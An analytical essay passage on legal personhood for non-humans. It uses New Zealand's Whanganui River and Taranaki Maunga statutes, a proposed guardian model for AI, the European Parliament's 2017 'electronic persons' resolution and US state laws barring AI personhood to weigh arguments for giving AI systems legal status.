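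Suppose a council wants to build a cycle bridge, like the one at Upokongaro, upriver from the city of Whanganui. If the bridge would stand on riverbed that the river owns, the council may need Te Pou Tupua's consent as landowner. It also needs a resource consent, the permit that New Zealand's environmental law requires. The authority deciding the permit must consider the river's status, and may find that Te Pou Tupua is an "affected person". Normally, once an affected person agrees in writing, the authority can disregard the effects on that person. Under section 63, however, the authority must still weigh any harm to the river even if Te Pou Tupua has approved the bridge.

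### Is the river's status hollow?

A company that wants to take water from the Whanganui, dam it or discharge waste into it needs a permit but, unlike the bridge-builders, does not need Te Pou Tupua's consent under section 46. Existing permits remain in force. Genesis Energy, which diverts water from the river's headwaters to generate electricity, has a seat on the group that writes the strategy for the river's health.

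Critics call the framework hollow, partly because Parliament made the river a person and gave it the riverbed but no right to the water. Defenders answer that the Act gives the river a permanent representative, money and land, and that officials can no longer ignore it. Both descriptions are accurate. The Act changes who takes part in decisions and what they must consider, but guarantees very little about the outcome.

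The defenders' case looks stronger when compared with what happened in India. In March 2017 the Uttarakhand High Court, citing the New Zealand legislation as inspiration, declared the Ganges and Yamuna living entities with rights. India's Supreme Court blocked the ruling within months. Karsten Brensing, who has worked on legal personhood for animals since 2015 and now works on it for AI, blames the failure on the lack of new institutions. The High Court had given guardianship to the same administration that had failed to control the rivers' pollution for decades.

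New Zealand used the model again in January 2025, when Parliament unanimously made the mountain Taranaki Maunga and its surrounding land a legal person (Lewis-Hall, *Rights of Nature and Nonhuman Animal Rights*). Eight people speak for it, four appointed by a trust of the local iwi and four by the Minister of Conservation. Parliament amended the river Act in July 2026, changing a line about outdoor access but not the river's status.

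### From the river to AI

The argument for AI personhood that people draw from the river is short:

1. The Whanganui River has no mind.
2. The Whanganui River is a legal person.
3. So a legal person needs no mind, and an AI system's lack of consciousness does not bar it from becoming one.

The conclusion follows, as the legal personhood of companies had already shown. But the argument shows only that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, and gives no reason to do so.

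Parliament made the river a legal person to settle a grievance with people who regard the river as an ancestor and who, in the words of section 13, have "an inalienable connection with, and responsibility to" it. They would not accept the first premise as it stands, because they regard the river as a spiritual being as well as a body of water. No AI system has a comparable history with a people whom the state has wronged. People do become attached to chatbots, but Parliament was responding to more than attachment.

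Lewis-Hall's evidence indicates that the New Zealand statutes imply little about the legal status of anything else. Nobody mentioned animals in the parliamentary debates he cites on the Taranaki bill, and the Act gives no rights to the animals living on the mountain. If making a mountain a person did nothing for its birds, which can suffer, it is hard to see why it would help a computer program.

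Combining the river with Kaavan's case does not help the argument for AI rights either. Minallah wrote that "An object or thing without 'life' has no right", which excludes any AI system that is not alive, however intelligent it is. A defender of AI rights could reasonably object that suffering would matter just as much in a machine, but that argument rests on sentience and does not need the river case.

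It is also unclear who would speak for an AI system, and what they would say. Te Pou Tupua must promote the river's health and well-being, which people broadly understand to mean clean water, living fish and communities that can use the river. A mindless program has no obvious equivalent. Its guardian might want it to keep running, to stay unmodified or to do its job well, and nothing about the program settles which of these is good for it. If an AI system does have a mind, it may disagree with its guardian, a problem that does not arise with the river.

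The hardest difference to deal with between the river and an AI agent is that the agent can send messages, move money and agree to terms without anyone approving each step. Two people do everything the river does in law. When the river floods a farm, its intent is not at issue, and section 56 largely excludes its liability as owner of the bed it received from the Crown. Legislators who made an AI agent a person would have to decide three things the river Act did not need to cover: whether the agent's acts bind it, who pays when they cause harm, and whether its guardian could undo them.

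### Brensing's guardian model

Brensing proposes to address these problems by adapting the guardian model for AI systems that have developed interests of their own. Each system would get two companies. The operating company would own assets and make contracts independently, while a holding company above it would keep a veto and the power to shut it down. If either side broke the agreement between them, the operating company would stop functioning. Brensing says this structure does for such systems what Te Pou Tupua does for the Whanganui.

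The proposal deals with action better than the river Act does, since it assumes that the AI system will act and gives somebody the power to stop it. But Te Pou Tupua, the river's guardian, must act in the river's interests and cannot end its existence, while the holding company can shut down the entity it looks after. Unless the company's own rules require otherwise, it could do so for the benefit of whoever controls the company.

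The exit rule makes this worse for the AI system. Because a breach by either side stops the operating company, the humans could end the arrangement by breaching it themselves. They would have some reason not to, since they would lose whatever the company earned for them, but the AI system would lose its legal existence. To protect it, the agreement would need something like New Zealand's joint appointments, with some of the guardians chosen by people who don't profit from the system.

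## Electronic persons: the European Parliament's 2017 proposal and what followed

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". Members wanted to know who should pay when a robot hurts someone and no human is clearly at fault. Parliament dropped the idea within four years. Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood, in some cases because legislators were also worried about liability.

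### From draft to resolution

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft, dated 31 May 2016, for Parliament's legal affairs committee. She suggested a status of electronic person "with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage the robot caused. The committee approved an amended report in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The version that the full Parliament adopted omitted the reference to rights.

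In paragraph 59 of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asks the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions", and lists six. The first five concern insurance, compensation funds, limited liability and a register of robots. The last, 59(f), is to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. Under it, the most advanced autonomous machines, if not others, could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

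None of this created law. The Commission normally has the sole right to propose EU legislation, and Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union only lets Parliament ask it for a proposal. If the Commission declines, it only has to give its reasons. A proposal would still have needed the agreement of Parliament and the member states' ministers to become law.

In paragraph 65, Parliament formally requested a directive that follows the recommendations in an annex. Those recommendations include compulsory insurance backed by a fund but do not mention electronic persons. In paragraph 56, the members also noted that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

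Published counts of the final vote differ, and it is not clear why. The European Parliament's procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, while its press service reported 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Both counts exceed the 376 votes that Article 225 required, a majority of all 751 members.

### Who pays for a broken hip

Parliament thought existing law worked well enough when a victim could trace the harm to a human who should have foreseen and avoided it. It worried about robots that learn from experience and then do something nobody foresaw. The EU's 1985 product liability directive made producers liable without proof of carelessness, but the victim still had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

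Suppose a delivery robot spends a year learning its route, starts cutting a corner, and knocks down a pedestrian. Her broken hip costs her €200,000 in care and lost earnings.

If she sues the maker under the 1985 rules, the maker will say that the robot had no defect when it left the factory and learned the behaviour later. If she wins anyway, a company that can afford the damages pays them in full. If she loses, she can try to show that the owner was careless, which may be no easier.

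Under compulsory insurance, the maker or owner must insure the robot, as drivers insure cars. If the law also holds the insured party liable regardless of fault, the insurer pays the €200,000 and she doesn't have to explain how the robot learned to cut corners. If the policy covered only negligence, she would still have to prove negligence. A fund pays if the policy has lapsed.

If the robot is an electronic person, she sues the robot. Suppose the maker and owner put €50,000 in its name when it went on sale. She only has to identify the robot, perhaps from a registration number, but its €50,000 leaves her €150,000 short. The law could let her claim the rest from the maker or owner, or require the robot to carry insurance. But then the maker, owner or insurer pays most of the damages, and it's hard to see what the robot's personhood has added.

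The main objection to electronic persons is that they would shield makers and leave victims to claim against a defendant that cannot pay. Parliament saw part of the problem and asked in paragraph 52 that no future law limit damages for personal injury just because a robot caused it. That would preserve the pedestrian's right to €200,000, but a defendant with €50,000 could not pay it in full. Another option on the same list as 59(f) could also have shielded makers, by giving them, programmers, owners and users limited liability if they paid into a fund.

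The case for electronic persons is somewhat better for contracts. Parliament noted that some machines can choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude agreements. In 59(f), it suggested that the new status might apply to robots that deal with others independently. If a machine owned money and could bind itself by contract, the other side could sue it. AI agents have made this question more practical than it was in 2017. Still, a legislature could simply bind whoever deploys an agent to what the agent agrees to.

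### The open letter, and what Europe did instead

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission opposing electronic personhood. They thought science fiction had led Parliament to overestimate what robots could do. The resolution does open with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague.

The letter also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model for robots. Robots with the legal status of humans would acquire human rights, those with the status of companies would need humans to represent and direct them, and those with the status of trusts would need a human trustee.

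Supporters replied that they had only ever meant a legal device for handling liability, something like a company's status, with no human rights attached. That answers the worry about human rights, but an electronic person might still have no money to pay compensation. Companies can run out of money too, and the law tolerates this partly because limited liability encourages people to invest. Whether investment in robots needs the same encouragement is a question of industrial policy and doesn't depend on the robots' own interests.

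The Commission did not take up electronic persons in the AI strategy it published that same month. An expert group it had appointed reported in November 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute any harm they caused to existing people or organisations. Parliament came to the same view in October 2020. In a new resolution on AI liability, it rejected legal personality for AI systems and proposed that operators of high-risk systems be liable regardless of fault and carry insurance.

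The Commission's next attempt, the AI Liability Directive proposed in September 2022, also failed. It would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

A new Product Liability Directive did pass in 2024. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would make the pedestrian's claim against the maker much stronger without making the robot an electronic person, but she would still lose if the robot was not defective.

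### American states rule it out

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, it also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Tammy Nichols, then a state representative, explained that "[w]e don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". North Dakota followed in 2023.

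Utah's H.B. 249, in force since May 2024, has the longest list. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of the following:

- artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land and real property
- atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather
- plants, nonhuman animals and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being"

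Utah's ban covers AI, but AI was not the main reason for it. A news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists describes the bill as a response to activists who wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The bill's author also cited the New York litigation over Happy the elephant, according to a press release from the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025). Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* treats the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against attempts to extend personhood to animals, nature and machines. Citing the Whanganui River in favour of AI personhood can therefore also hurt the case for it, because opposition to rights for nature can help produce bans that cover AI, as it did in Utah.

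Other states have copied the list. Tony Rost's opinion essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri contain the same eleven categories. The sponsor of Washington's bill introduced it three months after voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights.

Bills aimed only at machines tend to have a different purpose. Tennessee enacted one in April 2026, and FastDemocracy's *HB 849* records that "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine". The list does not include animals or rivers. In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors cite companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and a Wyoming candidate who tried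 to run a chatbot for office.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Maynard, wanted to stop people using AI to "claim legal standing or avoid accountability" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). The bill seems to have stalled. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April, and in June Maynard was talking about reintroducing some of his AI ideas in new versions (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In September a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill that would deny AI personhood and prevent people from using it as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

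Ohio's pending bill, H.B. 469, comes closest to a direct answer to the European proposal. According to an official analysis by the Ohio Legislature, an AI system could not own property, marry, or serve as a company's director. Any assets associated with the system would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so a robot could not have its own €50,000. The sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

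Delvaux and Claggett both wanted victims to be able to hold somebody responsible. Delvaux thought a robot might one day have to fill that role, while Claggett thinks this would let the real culprit escape. The worked example supports Claggett on this point, but a ban on personhood doesn't compensate anybody, so a state that passes one still needs a rule about which human pays.

Rost objects that these laws settle an open scientific question. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. He doesn't think these odds demand precautions now, though Sebo presumably does. Rost proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review.

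Rost's complaint fits some of the laws better than others. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient", and Missouri has a similar bill. Those are factual claims that could turn out to be false. The personhood sections in Utah and Tennessee make no claim about consciousness, and a legislature can refuse legal personhood to a being without denying that it feels anything, as most American legislatures do with dogs. Rost also writes that every such law closes the question "permanently". That is too strong, because a later legislature can ordinarily repeal a statute, though he may be right that few will bother.

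### The lawsuit against Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project sued Utah on 29 January 2025 in the state's Third Judicial District Court in Salt Lake City. In its complaint, it calls H.B. 249 an "attempt to mandate legal conclusions" (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). It accepts that legislators may change the law, but argues that they may not stop judges from considering whether the common law recognises a nonhuman person. It says H.B. 249 violates the separation of powers and three other provisions of Utah's constitution.

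The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the group has no standing to sue and that the dispute is a political question for the legislature. It also denied that the law breaches any of the four provisions. The group filed its opposition on 4 April 2025. The case was still pending in late June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

One of the group's arguments, which Davis makes in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, is that Utah already treats pets as legal persons for a limited purpose because it lets people leave money in trust for an animal's care. If so, H.B. 249 might make those trusts unenforceable, as the group also argues in a summary in the State Bar of Michigan's *Animal Law Section Newsletter* (2025). The state could respond by pointing to the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood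 Amendments)*, which defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of some other person. A court could read that as the full set of rights and obligations, in which case an animal could still have a single entitlement under a trust. But on that reading, the law might not stop a judge from recognising a single right for an elephant either.

Some people interested in AI have taken up the case. A forum post, *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences*, calls it the first substantial court battle over legal personhood for AI models, but acknowledges that the group's own goals have more to do with animals. If the group won on its main argument, Utah's judges could again consider claims to personhood, but no AI system would become a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) told the court that the case "is not an attempt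 to extend legal personhood to nonhuman entities".

### What the 2017 proposal can support

A supporter of AI rights can fairly say that a major parliament once thought legal status for machines was worth studying. Electronic persons would also have held rights of a kind, because a robot must be able to own money to pay damages. On Salmond's definition, such a robot would have been a legal person.

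But an electronic person's property would have been meant to compensate the people it injured. Parliament showed no concern in the resolution for robots' own welfare. When it discussed emotional bonds between people and robots, it worried about the effect on the people. It described a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", which is very different from the autonomy that the Nonhuman Rights Project claims for elephants. Its definition of a smart robot also requires "at least a minor physical support", so a chatbot on a remote server might not have qualified.

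Holding a robot liable and giving it nothing in return can be unfair to the robot only if it can be wronged. Someone who argues for AI rights on the grounds that duties and rights belong together would therefore be assuming what the argument was supposed to establish. Liability doesn't show that a robot can be wronged, just as it doesn't show that a company can.

The status proposed in paragraph 59(f) would have made a robot liable for harm it caused to others without protecting it from harm, so a robot with feelings could have become an electronic person and been no better off. The same resolution includes a model licence under which designers should build in "kill switches".
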